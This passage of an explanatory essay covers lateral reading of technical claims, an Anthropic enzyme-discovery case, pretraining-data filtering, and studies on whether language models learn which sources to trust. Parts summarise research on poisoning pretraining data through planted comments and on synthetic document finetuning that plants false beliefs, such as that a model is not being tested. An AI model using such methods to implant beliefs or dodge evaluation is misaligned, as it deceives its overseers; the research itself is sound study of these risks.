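Lateral reading works unusually well on advocacy sites, because a reader who learns who funds the site often has little else to find out. With a technical claim, what the source stands to gain is usually obvious from the start, so searching for the evidence behind the claim and for independent tests is more useful. Such a search would now turn up the FTC's complaint about Workado's AI detector, but it might find nothing useful about the monitor.

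There is little evidence on technical claims, but it is mildly encouraging. The medical problems that Brodsky and colleagues gave students included a baking soda treatment for cancer and an accurate report that most breast cancer patients don't need chemotherapy. About a quarter of the students who had the lessons got these right, and none of the other students did. Doctors had already written a great deal about both subjects.

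Sometimes it is better to examine the page itself than to leave it and look up the source. Wineburg and McGrew cite research in which mathematicians deliberately ignored the author of a paper because the name would distract them from the argument. A competent reader can check a proof from the text alone. They also cite a study in which people who knew more about cars were better at spotting errors in Wikipedia. An experimental claim falls somewhere between these cases and the advocacy site. An expert can notice a bad method from the page, but can't tell from it whether another laboratory would get the same result.

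### A worked case: Claude and the enzyme system

Anthropic's announcement *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) is a good test of the method because it makes a technical claim, comes from an interested party, and drew wide coverage within days. The company reported that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system with only high-level direction from its scientists.

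The system is in the DNA of jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. It contains a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene, and a long row of repeated DNA sequences. It is compared to CRISPR, now the basis of a widely used gene-editing tool, because biologists first noticed CRISPR as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA. The four claims are that the pattern exists, that nobody had noticed it before, that Claude found it largely alone, and that it may work somewhat like CRISPR.

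A vertical reader would find reasons to trust the announcement. It quotes Feng Zhang, a leading CRISPR researcher, who called the finding "genuinely intriguing", and it comes with a technical report that has an abstract and references. The historians in Wineburg and McGrew's study trusted the College's page for similar reasons.

A lateral reader might next find Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), an unsigned round-up that deserves little trust on its own. But it links to its sources, so it can help with this claim as SourceWatch helped Checker A. One link leads to the technical report by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. All six authors work for Anthropic, and the report had not gone through peer review.

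The report also makes the claim about Claude's independence more precise. According to Bot Mutiny, the agents carried out the first search without human intervention, but in the later phase the authors directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude". Readers who continue past the word "autonomously" can therefore find these limits in the company's own account.

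Much of the press coverage adds little. Smithsonian magazine's *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) introduced the work as a major advance because the AI had made the discovery mostly on its own. Manney (2026) put the claim of novelty in the headline, *An AI Went Looking Through DNA and Found Something Humans Had Missed*, but the article also quotes Anthropic's statement that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and that Claude "appears to be the first" to notice the repeats and the partner gene. A reader who treated the number of headlines as evidence would believe more than Anthropic had claimed.

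The search becomes more useful when it reaches people who work on such enzymes. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a republished New York Times story, reports an objection from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen. Mestre said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published its findings but had shared unpublished information with Claude while using it for research. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the New York Times that "many of us know about these systems". It isn't clear whether he meant the enzymes, which Anthropic agrees were known, or the repeats.

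Copying can make an objection look more widely supported than it is, just as it can with a claim. *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*, from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, takes Mestre's account from the Times. The MIT Technology Review article summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026) does the same, so all these reports count as one source for his objection. The MIT article also includes a separate criticism from another biologist, who argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery lies in working out what it does.

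Anthropic and Mestre disagree about novelty partly because they mean different things by "novel". Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing the system, while Mestre was talking about unpublished work, so both can be right. A specialist could test Anthropic's statement by searching the literature, where one earlier description would refute it. A web search can't confirm Mestre's claim, because the evidence would be in dated drafts, data files and conversations with Claude. Both sides stand to gain credit, so their interests don't help much in deciding which to believe.

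It is even harder for an outsider to tell whether Claude had learned of the repeats from Mestre's team. Anadolu Ajansı reports that Mestre's main question was whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or had been steered partly by his team's work. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. An auditor with access to the training data and the complete session records could check this, but everyone else has to decide how far to trust Anthropic's denial.

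The comparison with CRISPR still needs to be tested in experiments. Yoon and colleagues found that infected *Staphylococcus* bacteria produce large amounts of RNA from the repeats, in separate units, which suggests that the repeats do something. But they have not shown that the enzyme is active, and they don't know what the system does for the virus. When Anthropic revised its announcement page on 28 October, it still described the function as unknown. To find out, biologists could purify the enzyme and see whether it copies RNA, then disable the system and see how that affects the virus. They could then alter individual repeats to learn whether they direct the enzyme to particular targets, as CRISPR's RNA guides do.

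## Does filtering web text remove unsupported claims?

Checking the claims about Claude's enzyme system takes several searches and the help of specialists. A developer preparing text for pretraining has billions of pages and only a fraction of a second for most of them. Filtering software therefore evaluates each page almost entirely by its own words, like the historian who never left the College's article. It doesn't look up the publisher or search for an independent test.

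Filtering can still help if it removes pages with unsupported claims more often than pages with supported ones. Suppose 12% of pages with a supported claim survive, and 8% of pages with an unsupported one. The odds that a surviving claim is supported are then 12/8, or 1.5, times what they were before filtering. If both kinds of page survive equally often, the corpus shrinks and the odds stay the same. Most filters select pages by language, repetition, topic and style, so for well-written pages the ratio probably isn't far above 1.

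### From crawl to corpus

*Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) describes one pipeline stage by stage. The team, at the company Essential AI, started with 101 collections of pages that Common Crawl gathered between 2013 and 2024, and kept about a tenth of the pages.

| Step | Share removed at this step | Pages left (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pages | – | 248.4 |
| Exact copies within a collection | 32.1% | 168.7 |
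| Exact copies across collections | 45.6% | 91.7 |
| Near-copies within a collection | 23.1% | 70.5 |
| Pages not in English | 50.8% | 34.8 |
| Pages that break quality rules | 32.1% | 23.6 |

The first step is text extraction, in which software strips out a page's code and layout and keeps the words. A claim can lose its support here, because charts disappear and tables may come out garbled. Hojel and colleagues have a label for pages that refer to a table or dataset missing from the extracted text.

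Deduplication, the removal of copies, accounts for most of the loss. Exact copies are easy to find, because the software computes a short code from each page's text, and equal texts give equal codes. For near-copies it computes 126 codes per page, in 14 groups of nine, and treats two pages as copies if all nine codes match in any group. Let *s* be the number of short phrases the two pages share, divided by the number that occur in either. Each code matches with probability *s*, so the probability of catching the pair is

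1 − (1 − *s*⁹)¹⁴

This comes to 99.9% for a copy with *s* = 0.9, but only about 3% for a reworded copy with *s* = 0.5.

Deduplication may well do more against unsupported claims than any other step. It removes the extra weight that word-for-word copies give the monitor post, but keeps a report from a laboratory that tests the monitor, because the laboratory will describe the result in its own words. However, Hojel and colleagues looked for near-copies only within each collection, so slightly different copies from different months can all remain.

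The quality rules remove pages that are barely prose. For example, a page fails if it has fewer than 50 words or if a single two-word phrase makes up more than 20% of its characters. The monitor post would pass easily. Some developers apply similar rules before removing copies.

Many developers then score every remaining page with a small model, called a quality classifier, and discard the pages below a threshold. When people call training data "high-quality", they usually mean that it has passed this step.

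### What quality classifiers imitate

DCLM is a public project for comparing ways of selecting training text. Its developers trained a classifier to recognise writing like the instructions and answers in OpenHermes 2.5, a machine-written collection, and the posts on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people explain difficult subjects simply. They kept the 10% of pages with the highest scores. This procedure would not reveal whether a clear, popular answer was wrong.

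FineWeb-Edu, another public dataset, normally includes only pages that score at least 3 on a scale of 0 to 5 for educational value. The language model Llama 3 70B scored pages first, and a much smaller model was then trained to reproduce its scores, because running the large one over the whole web would cost too much.

*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) reprints the scoring instructions. A page earns its first point for some basic information on an educational topic, even if the page also contains advertisements. It earns a third if it is coherent and introduces ideas relevant to school curricula, and a fifth if it is outstanding for teaching children. The instructions mention writing style three times and call for detailed reasoning at the top of the scale, but they never mention accuracy or evidence.

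These criteria could even work against well-supported technical claims. The fourth point requires material no harder than grade school level, and the fifth rules out complex content. A laboratory's report on its test of the monitor, with error rates and a description of the test set, would be unlikely to reach 3, while a friendly introduction to AI monitoring that repeated the company's 99% claim might easily do so. The classifier also accepts only 512 tokens, a few hundred words, so evidence further down a long page normally wouldn't affect the score.

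Both groups were looking for text that improves models' test scores, not for true statements. Textbook-like pages are probably more accurate on average than the web as a whole, so selecting them will also remove some unsupported claims.

### The same facts in Wikipedia's style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested how much a page's score depends on its presentation. They took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb, the larger dataset that FineWeb-Edu is drawn from, and had a language model rewrite each one in the style of Wikipedia. They told the model to keep every fact, add none, and stay within 10% of the original length. FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia then scored both versions.

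| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages that rose from 2 or below to the threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The figure for FineWeb-Edu is about 7% in the abstract, slightly higher than in the body of the paper. In a separate comparison, rewriting raised FineWeb-Edu's average score in all 26 subject areas.

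One page, a customer's note about a cup of tea with chocolate and rose, originally scored 0.52. The rewritten version, which included the words "a user recently prepared a cup of tea", scored 2.76. A lesson plan on binary code that already scored above 4 hardly changed.

Rewording a page adds no support to its claims, so the extra points can't be evidence of support. Anyone with a language model can now produce encyclopedic prose, so its likelihood ratio as a cue to credibility tends towards 1. A tidier page may still be better for teaching, although automatic rewriting must have introduced some errors, as the researchers acknowledge.

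Part of the problem seems to be the scores the classifiers learned from. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had master's students rate 100 pages using the same instructions, with three students rating each page. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama 3.1 70B's. But the researchers chose pages whose classifier scores changed most when rewritten, so the gap may be smaller for typical pages.

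Filters also seem to have trouble catching planted text. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed one pipeline's filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments.

### What classifier filtering achieves

Classifier filtering improves models' test scores, but *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) found that the usual explanation for this is mostly wrong. According to that explanation, filtering works because the classifier finds web pages resembling a small reference set of good text, which developers would train on directly if they had enough of it.

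In one experiment, models with 350 million parameters learned from increasingly selective samples of a web corpus, filtered using several reference sets in turn. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' answers to school science questions. But with all but one of the reference sets, strict filtering eventually made the models worse at predicting the reference text, even though one would expect it to help. In two cases they ended up worse at this than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

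The reason lies in what the classifier computes. If it works ideally, a page's score is

P(page in reference set) / [P(page in reference set) + P(page in web corpus)]

The order of the scores depends on a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a page is in the reference set with how probable it is on the ordinary web. The ratio doesn't measure whether the page's claims are true. Suppose one type of page makes up 4% of the reference set and 2% of the web, while another makes up 1% of the reference set and 0.1% of the web. The second type gets the higher score, 0.91 against 0.67, although it is less common in the reference set. A page can thus score well largely because it differs from most of the web, which contains a great deal of spam and broken text.

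Filtering web pages can produce better training data than the good text used to guide the filter. In one experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues built a reference set big enough to train on directly, and a model trained on it scored 50.1%. A model trained on web pages selected using that set as a guide scored 53.8%.

They also proposed a stricter test of whether a score measures quality. Training on cleaner text should make a model better even at predicting dirtier text, because clean text is easier to learn from. This mostly held when they made text dirtier by scrambling a larger share of the documents, but not when they ranked text by classifier score. They conclude that quality, as the classifier scores it, is close to similarity of style or subject. By that standard, a vendor's fluently written post on a suitable subject doesn't count as noise, whatever the evidence behind it.

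### A label for technical correctness

A developer could instead train a classifier to recognise correct pages. Hojel and colleagues come closest to this. They labelled each page in twelve categories, including technical correctness, rather than giving it a single score. The correctness labels run from "technically flawed", for pages with errors serious enough to undermine their content, through "partially correct" and "mostly correct" to "highly correct" and "exceptionally correct". A highly correct page has precise definitions, accurate explanations and "at most minimal errors". The top label is for flawless material such as formal proofs, and pages without enough context are labelled indeterminate.

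Hojel and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a language model with 32 billion parameters, to label about 105 million pages. They then trained a model with half a billion parameters to imitate it. Running this smaller model on all 23.6 billion pages took about 90,000 GPU hours. Both models were given only the text of each page, or extracts from the beginning, middle and end if the page was very long. Neither could look anything up, so the label is an estimate of the page's correctness based on that text and what the model learned in training.

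To check the labels, Hojel and colleagues compared them with those of two stronger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured agreement with a variant of Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

where *P*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *P*ₑ the rate expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. For technical correctness the 32-billion-parameter model reached 0.52 on random pages and 0.51 on scientific and technical ones, its lowest results in any category. Its average over all twelve was 0.74.

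The small model did better than its teacher, with 0.72 and 0.75, but this is less impressive than it looks. On the scientific pages it agreed with the stronger models 94% of the time, but chance alone would have produced 78%. Chance agreement gets that high when annotators keep using the same few labels, or when the rule for counting agreement is lenient. The rule here was rather lenient, since an annotator could give two labels and only one had to match.

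Nobody compared these labels with human judgements of correctness. Six people labelled 1,150 pages, but only for subject, document type, reasoning depth and educational level. Each person agreed more with the language models than with the other people, and Hojel and colleagues take this as a reason to use models as the reference. The argument doesn't carry over well to correctness, because models that learned from much the same web text may share false beliefs. Their agreement would then be no more independent than that of Goldman's experts who take their views from one source.

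Even a perfect label for a page would reveal little about any single claim on it. Suppose the monitor post has fifty accurate sentences about how language models work and how a monitor reads their outputs, and then gives the 99% figure. The page as a whole could fairly be labelled "highly correct". The label also concerns errors, and a figure can be unsupported without being wrong. A labeller who has only the post can't tell whether the company measured 99% or made it up.

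The label does select useful text for some purposes. In *Unlocking Latent Value*, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) trained models at Amazon on pages with one label at a time. Pages labeled highly correct generally gave better results than unfiltered ones, especially on programming tests. The programming result makes sense because one wrong character can break a program, and a model may be able to spot the error from the page. But the researchers measured benchmark performance, not whether the claims on the selected pages were true.

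The strongest single label was for "evergreen" pages, whose information stays valid for years. The definition classes product launches as time-sensitive, so a filter for evergreen text would probably drop both the monitor post and the news that a regulator had challenged the company's figure.

Varshney and colleagues also show how much a single quality score can miss. They took pages just below the top tier of a conventional ranking and kept the tenth of them that combined evergreen content with adequate educational level and reasoning. Models trained on these pages did better in mathematics and programming than models trained on the unfiltered top tier, though not on a broad test of general knowledge. The Yandex engineers had the same problem, so a classifier may give a low score to the page that contains the evidence.

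### The case for keeping everything

Some researchers doubt that developers will need to filter in the long run. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared filtered and unfiltered text by training increasingly large models for increasingly long periods. The title refers to Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that simple methods that use more computing power tend to outperform methods built on human judgement.

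Most of the comparisons used a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and five filtered versions of it. The strictest filter, modelled on DCLM, kept 2.1% of the text. The measure was each model's average prediction loss on three collections of text. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, most of the filters helped and seemed likely to continue helping. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample eventually gave a lower loss than all five filtered versions.

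The researchers then deliberately added two kinds of junk to the training data. The first was random strings built from a vocabulary of 10,000 invented words, such as "xkk" and "nyvo", which hurt small models but did less harm to larger ones. The second was additional web pages with their words in random order, which still contain some information because related words such as "France" and "Paris" appear on the same page. With enough training, a model with 330 million parameters did better with this scrambled text than without it, even when there was twice as much scrambled text as normal text. With eight times as much, the gain had not appeared by the end of training, though the researchers expected that it eventually would.

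Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on their full Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens would start to outperform training on a filtered version at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times as many as in the largest training run they cite. Until then, they expect filtering to remain important wherever computing power is scarce.

### Why fluent falsehoods are different

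A model can learn to recognise random strings after a word or two and predict them separately from ordinary prose. "The capital of France is Copenhagen" offers no such warning. It begins exactly like the true sentence, and the two compete for the same prediction. Suppose a share *q* of the sentences that begin this way end in "Copenhagen" and the rest end in "Paris". If the model gives "Copenhagen" probability *p*, its average penalty is

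−*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*)

which is lowest when *p* = *q*. A larger model can match *q* more closely, but matching it means reproducing the share of false statements, unless something else on the page shows which ones are false.

Mohri and colleagues agree that such text could do harm. They expect a model that sees enough sentences about Copenhagen to learn the wrong capital, but they didn't train one to test this. Their mathematical explanation of why junk is harmless also depends on the distinction. In their simplified model, a network with enough capacity can learn both good and bad material without doing worse on the good, but only on the assumption that the inputs for different tasks never overlap. That is roughly true of random strings but not of rival answers to the same question.

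One of their measurements supports this. The model trained with scrambled pages lost its advantage at the first word of a document, before there is any way to tell whether the document is scrambled. The researchers don't expect larger models to avoid this problem. It matters little for scrambled text, which soon becomes easy to recognize, but there may never be a sign that a fluent claim is false.

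Their main defence is that the web contains few such falsehoods. They searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported it and 0.14 contradicted it. In world religions, the averages were 5.89 and 0.00. This is reassuring about textbook facts, which many people have written about independently, but less so about a new product claim, because everything written about it may come from the company and people repeating what the company said.

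The monitor example shows that different stages of filtering can have opposite effects. Suppose the post and its twenty copies say that the monitor catches 99% of deceptive outputs, and one laboratory reports 70% in a similarly worded sentence. A model that reproduced the proportions in all 22 pages would give "99" a probability of 21/22, or about 0.95. If deduplication removed all twenty copies, the probability would fall to 0.5. If a quality classifier then discarded the laboratory's report as too technical, the probability would rise to 1.

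## Do models learn from training text which sources to believe?

A model that trains on both the monitor company's post and the laboratory's report can keep the penalty low on both without choosing between 99% and 70%. If the start of each page shows who wrote it, the model can predict "99" on the company's page and "70" on the laboratory's. Pretraining therefore encourages a model to learn what each source tends to write. It encourages the model to discount a source only where relying on that source would make other text harder to predict.

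Buyers' reviews could be such text. Suppose nine in ten of them report 70% and the rest repeat the company's figure of 99%. A model that relies on the company's figure, and gives "99" a probability of 0.9 and "70" a probability of 0.1, has an average penalty of 2.08 on the reviews. Swapping the two probabilities lowers the penalty to 0.33, but the model has then learned only about one monitor. To better predict the first reviews of the next company's product, it would have to learn that vendors' figures generally don't match what other people report.

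### When distrust improves prediction

Models seem to filter out few errors when nothing indicates where a statement comes from. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a generated error. The test compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the wrong solutions the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution 50% of the combined probability.

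When the errors were random, the correct solution's share was 59% in a model with 86 million parameters and about 55–57% in larger models of up to 3 billion. When the errors all followed one false rule, its share in the larger models stayed within one percentage point of 50%. In one differently constructed test, the correct solution had a modest advantage over a single false rule, so consistency may not be the whole explanation. When consistent errors outnumbered correct solutions by four to one, the model preferred the error in 90% of cases.

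If the 99% figure is wrong, its twenty copies are a consistent error of this kind. But unlike Krestnikov's problems, claims on web pages come with context, which can provide evidence about them. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that calls the moon landing a hoax. A model that represents this claim as false can raise the probability that the text will also call the Earth flat.

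They calculate how much this helps in a simple case. Each text states two facts. With probability ρ both are true, and otherwise both are random. A model that knows the facts but ignores the first one when predicting the second must always allow for both possibilities. A model that uses the first to infer which kind of text it is reading saves, on average,

−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

when there are many possible wrong answers. The saving is 0.69 if half the texts are true, but only 0.06 if 99% are. Small models that trained on such texts first memorised the facts, and then more slowly developed an internal signal that separated true openings from false ones.

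"True" here means whichever claim appears most often in the training text, so a popular falsehood would count as true. The saving also depends on false claims clustering together. As evidence that they do, Ravfogel and colleagues use a collection of articles in which annotators labelled each event as certain to have happened or certain not to have happened. About 2% of the events were labelled certain not to have happened, and two such events appeared in the same article twice as often as chance would predict. This evidence is rather indirect, because an article that correctly reports that something didn't happen makes no false claim.

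A named source gives the model more evidence about its reliability, since its name can recur across many claims. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions that named no outlet and matched either TechNews's version or BusinessNews's. When asked about the other 20, the model gave TechNews's version 98% of the time if all the unlabelled descriptions had matched TechNews, 100% if 90% had, 92% if 75% had and 60% if half had.

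In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) found that models already favour some kinds of source over others after pretraining. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model conflicting biographies of invented people. When a newspaper-style text and a novel-style text disagreed, the model favoured the newspaper's version about 64% of the time. It also favoured correctly spelled texts over poorly spelled ones about 60% of the time. In a separate series of models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

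Li and colleagues suspected that these preferences come from agreement with other text, and tested this with biographies from two groups of invented newspapers. Some people also had extra biographies in a neutral style, while the rest had only one biography from each group. When the extra biographies favoured one group by nine to one, the model also sided with that group about people without extra biographies. When they were evenly split, the model had almost no preference. The same procedure could erase or reverse the preference for newspaper style over novels.

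This result is only partly reassuring, because the experiment did not distinguish support from repetition. If every vendor's figure is copied twenty times and contradicted by one independent test, vendors will be in the majority across the whole corpus. A model with the preferences that Li and colleagues describe could then learn to trust vendors more than the laboratories that test their products. Removing the copies before training would therefore affect individual claims and could also change which kind of source looks reliable.

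### An experiment with random tags

These experiments show models choosing between rival versions of a claim. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) found that a source's record also changed how much a model later learned from that source when nothing contradicted it. The paper calls this implicit meta-learning, meaning that a model learns through ordinary training to absorb more from text that carries signs of being useful. Other researchers had designed training procedures specifically to make models better at learning, but this effect arose without one.

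The researchers took 4,000 famous people and six questions about each, on topics such as nationality and occupation. They replaced every name with an alias. A definition linked the alias to the person by listing a tag, the alias and the name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tag was a random six-character string that meant nothing to the model beforehand. Separate texts contained questions and answers about the alias, such as what xyz did (she was a queen).

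They then fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages.

1. The first stage contained definitions and questions. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other tag never did. For example, an unreliable definition might identify abc as Socrates while the answers had abc living in the United Kingdom.
2. The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, some with each tag. Without any questions, this stage gave the model no reason to treat the tags differently.

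Finally, the researchers asked the model questions about the new aliases, counting an answer as correct if it matched the definition. The model did better on aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag. The gap was small but clear over 20 repetitions with different random tags. It was larger when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias.

The model predicted the wording of both kinds of definition about equally well during training, so it had memorised the ones tagged unreliable too. It relied on them less when it answered because it treated them as less credible.

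The model didn't completely ignore even a source that was constantly contradicted. It did slightly worse on first-stage aliases with an unreliable definition than on aliases with no definition, so it had absorbed some of the false links.

The effect first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with model size. A model can only use the information that abc is Socrates if it has learned where Socrates lived, and larger models have learned more such facts. They may therefore show a stronger effect without being better at assessing sources.

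The researchers also varied how reliable the tags were. When each tag was right half the time, the model treated them alike. As the tags became more informative, the model favored the more reliable one more strongly. When the good tag was right 95% of the time and the bad one 5%, the model absorbed the good tag's false definitions more than the bad tag's true ones, even though the first-stage answers showed which definitions were true. A source with an excellent record could therefore get an occasional falsehood accepted, as the falsifiers could in the simulations of copying between websites.

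One result doesn't fit this pattern. In the second stage, some definitions had a third tag that the model had never seen. When the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on definitions with this new tag than on those with the reliable one. They could not explain this, and the model did better with the reliable tag again when they combined the two stages into one. The two-stage result suggests that the model may have learned to distrust the unreliable source without learning any special trust in the reliable one. If pretraining worked the same way, a model might initially give an unknown vendor as much credit as a laboratory with a long record.

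### How a tag could change what a model learns

Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider two explanations, which are compatible. One concerns gradients. A gradient lists how the penalty on a text would change if each weight increased slightly, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. In the simplest form of training, a small step of size η on a definition *D* reduces the penalty on a related answer *Q* by about

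η ∇*L*(*D*) · ∇*L*(*Q*)

where ∇*L* is the gradient of the penalty. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the definition also helps the model answer the question. If they are at right angles, the model can memorise the definition without getting any better at the question.

The first stage might align these gradients more closely for the reliable tag than for the unreliable one. The researchers measured the angle between them after that stage, before the model had seen any of the new aliases, and found that they were better aligned for the reliable tag. They also expected the effect to weaken if the model averaged over more texts at each step, because theory suggests that such averaging weakens training's tendency to align gradients. The effect did weaken, and almost disappeared when each step used all the data. But the model's general performance also fell, so this part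 of the evidence isn't conclusive.

The other explanation is selective retrieval, in which the model might store definitions slightly differently depending on their tag and learn to retrieve mainly the reliable ones when it answers. To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier to identify which tag an alias's definition had carried from the model's internal activity as it processed a question. The classifier did no better than chance when the definitions had the usual order of tag, alias and name. The model therefore probably doesn't recall the tag and then decide whether to believe the definition, but it may still have learned to retrieve only from where it stores reliable definitions.

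The effect also depended on word order. When the tag came after the name, the effect disappeared from the direct questions and weakened on the others, because a tag can't affect how the model predicts a name that comes before it. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that their model learned to group newspapers by reliability when the newspaper's name began the biography, but not when the name came at the end. Web pages often put the author's name or the disclosure of a commercial interest at the bottom, where it may teach the model less. A label at the top, such as the page's web address, could avoid this problem.

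### Forty thousand documents about one claim

Later work suggests that apparent credibility may not matter much in more realistic text. Slocum and colleagues used synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on many machine-written documents that treat a chosen claim as true. Researchers use this method to study how models behave when they hold a particular false belief, such as that nobody is testing them.

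They chose 24 false facts with different degrees of plausibility. Some were invented recent events, some were subtle technical errors, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air, and some were egregious, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each fact they generated 40,000 documents in varied formats, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and trained a separate copy of a model with 70 billion parameters on them, along with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They then measured belief depth, which is how far a planted claim behaves like something the model learned in the normal way. They used three kinds of test:

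- **Generality.** Does the model use the claim in tasks that don't mention it? After learning that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, for example, the model had to write code for a smart oven.
- **Robustness.** Does the model keep to the claim when told to examine its beliefs, or after another model has argued against it for several turns?
- **Internal representation.** Does a classifier that separates true from false statements, using the model's internal activity, count the claim as true?

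Most of the planted claims did well on all three, but the egregious ones were fragile. A stricter classifier, which the researchers trained on a smaller model, could still distinguish most planted claims from real knowledge, but it failed on the most plausible ones.

The researchers then tested which properties of the documents had produced the belief. They made one version in which every person and institution was real and well known, one with believable invented names, and one with no names or affiliations. These changes made no clear difference to belief. Replacing technical language with everyday wording lowered belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it is hard to tell which change was responsible.

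Other properties mattered more. Revising poor documents to make them consistent with one another, or to state the claim more directly, produced much stronger belief. Making them more realistic helped much less. Belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, though egregious claims needed more. The probability the model assigned to the false claim before training also predicted success fairly well (*r*² was near 0.6 on most tests).

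Even an outright warning had little effect. The researchers began every document by stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version of the warning also identified which parts were untrue. When asked, the models could easily tell that these documents were untrustworthy, but training on them still made the models believe all but the egregious claims.

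### Why the results differ

The two experiments tested credibility in quite different conditions.

| | Krasheninnikov and colleagues | Slocum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per model | Thousands | One |
| Texts per claim | One definition, repeated | 40,000 documents |
| Sign of credibility | Random tag, normally at the start | Names of people and institutions |
| Text contradicting the weak source | In the first stage, always | None among the synthetic documents |
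| Comparison | Both sources in one model | Separate models |
| Effect of credibility | Small but clear | No clear difference |

The most important difference is probably that the documents in the second experiment didn't contradict each other. In the first experiment, a model that treated the unreliable tag as reliable would have mispredicted thousands of answers. In the second, every document about cakes listed the baking temperature as 450°F, so a model that gave less weight to the less impressive documents would have predicted the rest worse. Most of the claims did conflict with what the model had learned in pretraining, but that affected documents with famous names and those with no names equally.

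However, Krasheninnikov and colleagues' second stage also contained no contradiction, and the gap still appeared. The gap seems to require an earlier record, built up over many claims, that connects a recognisable sign with being wrong. In an image version of their experiment, the effect needed at least 50 examples of each kind and grew as they added more. Slocum and colleagues taught each model a single false fact, so any record of an institution's reliability had to come from pretraining rather than fine-tuning.

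Pretraining text may well have shown famous institutions to be reliable. But Slocum and colleagues compared them with unknown institutions and with no institution at all, never with a source the model had reason to distrust. The anomaly with the unseen tag suggests that a model may trust an unknown source as much as a reliable one. If so, we would expect no difference between the versions Slocum and colleagues tested, and the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

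The number of documents could also hide a modest effect of famous names. If a document without famous names taught the model only half as much, 40,000 of them would still teach it as much as 20,000 with famous names, and 10,000 documents were already enough to produce strong belief in many of the claims on the simpler tests. This can't be the full explanation, because some of the harder tests left room for improvement, and famous names didn't help there either.

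Model size doesn't explain the difference. Implicit meta-learning was stronger in the larger models that Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested, so if only size mattered, a model with 70 billion parameters would show a stronger effect.

The warnings are harder to reconcile with the idea that models learn to discount bad sources, because they are explicit signs of unreliability and come at the top of the page. However, they had no track record, since nothing in the fine-tuning text penalised the model for using a claim that followed a warning. Understanding a warning while reading it is also different from learning less because of it. This fits a small result from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, who trained a model only on the second-stage definitions, with "is" and "is not" in place of the random tags. The model absorbed the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when asked directly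 about identity, but not when asked about attributes such as nationality. The ordinary meaning of the words wasn't enough to make the model discount the negative statements consistently.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, show more directly that the number of claims matters. They trained a model on synthetic documents about many different facts, putting each fact in a special tag before its document. They wanted the model to believe any fact in the tag, including facts absent from its training. The model used such facts as its own knowledge, without mentioning the prompt, 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000. With only 40 training facts, increasing the number of documents per fact from 100 to 500 made little difference.

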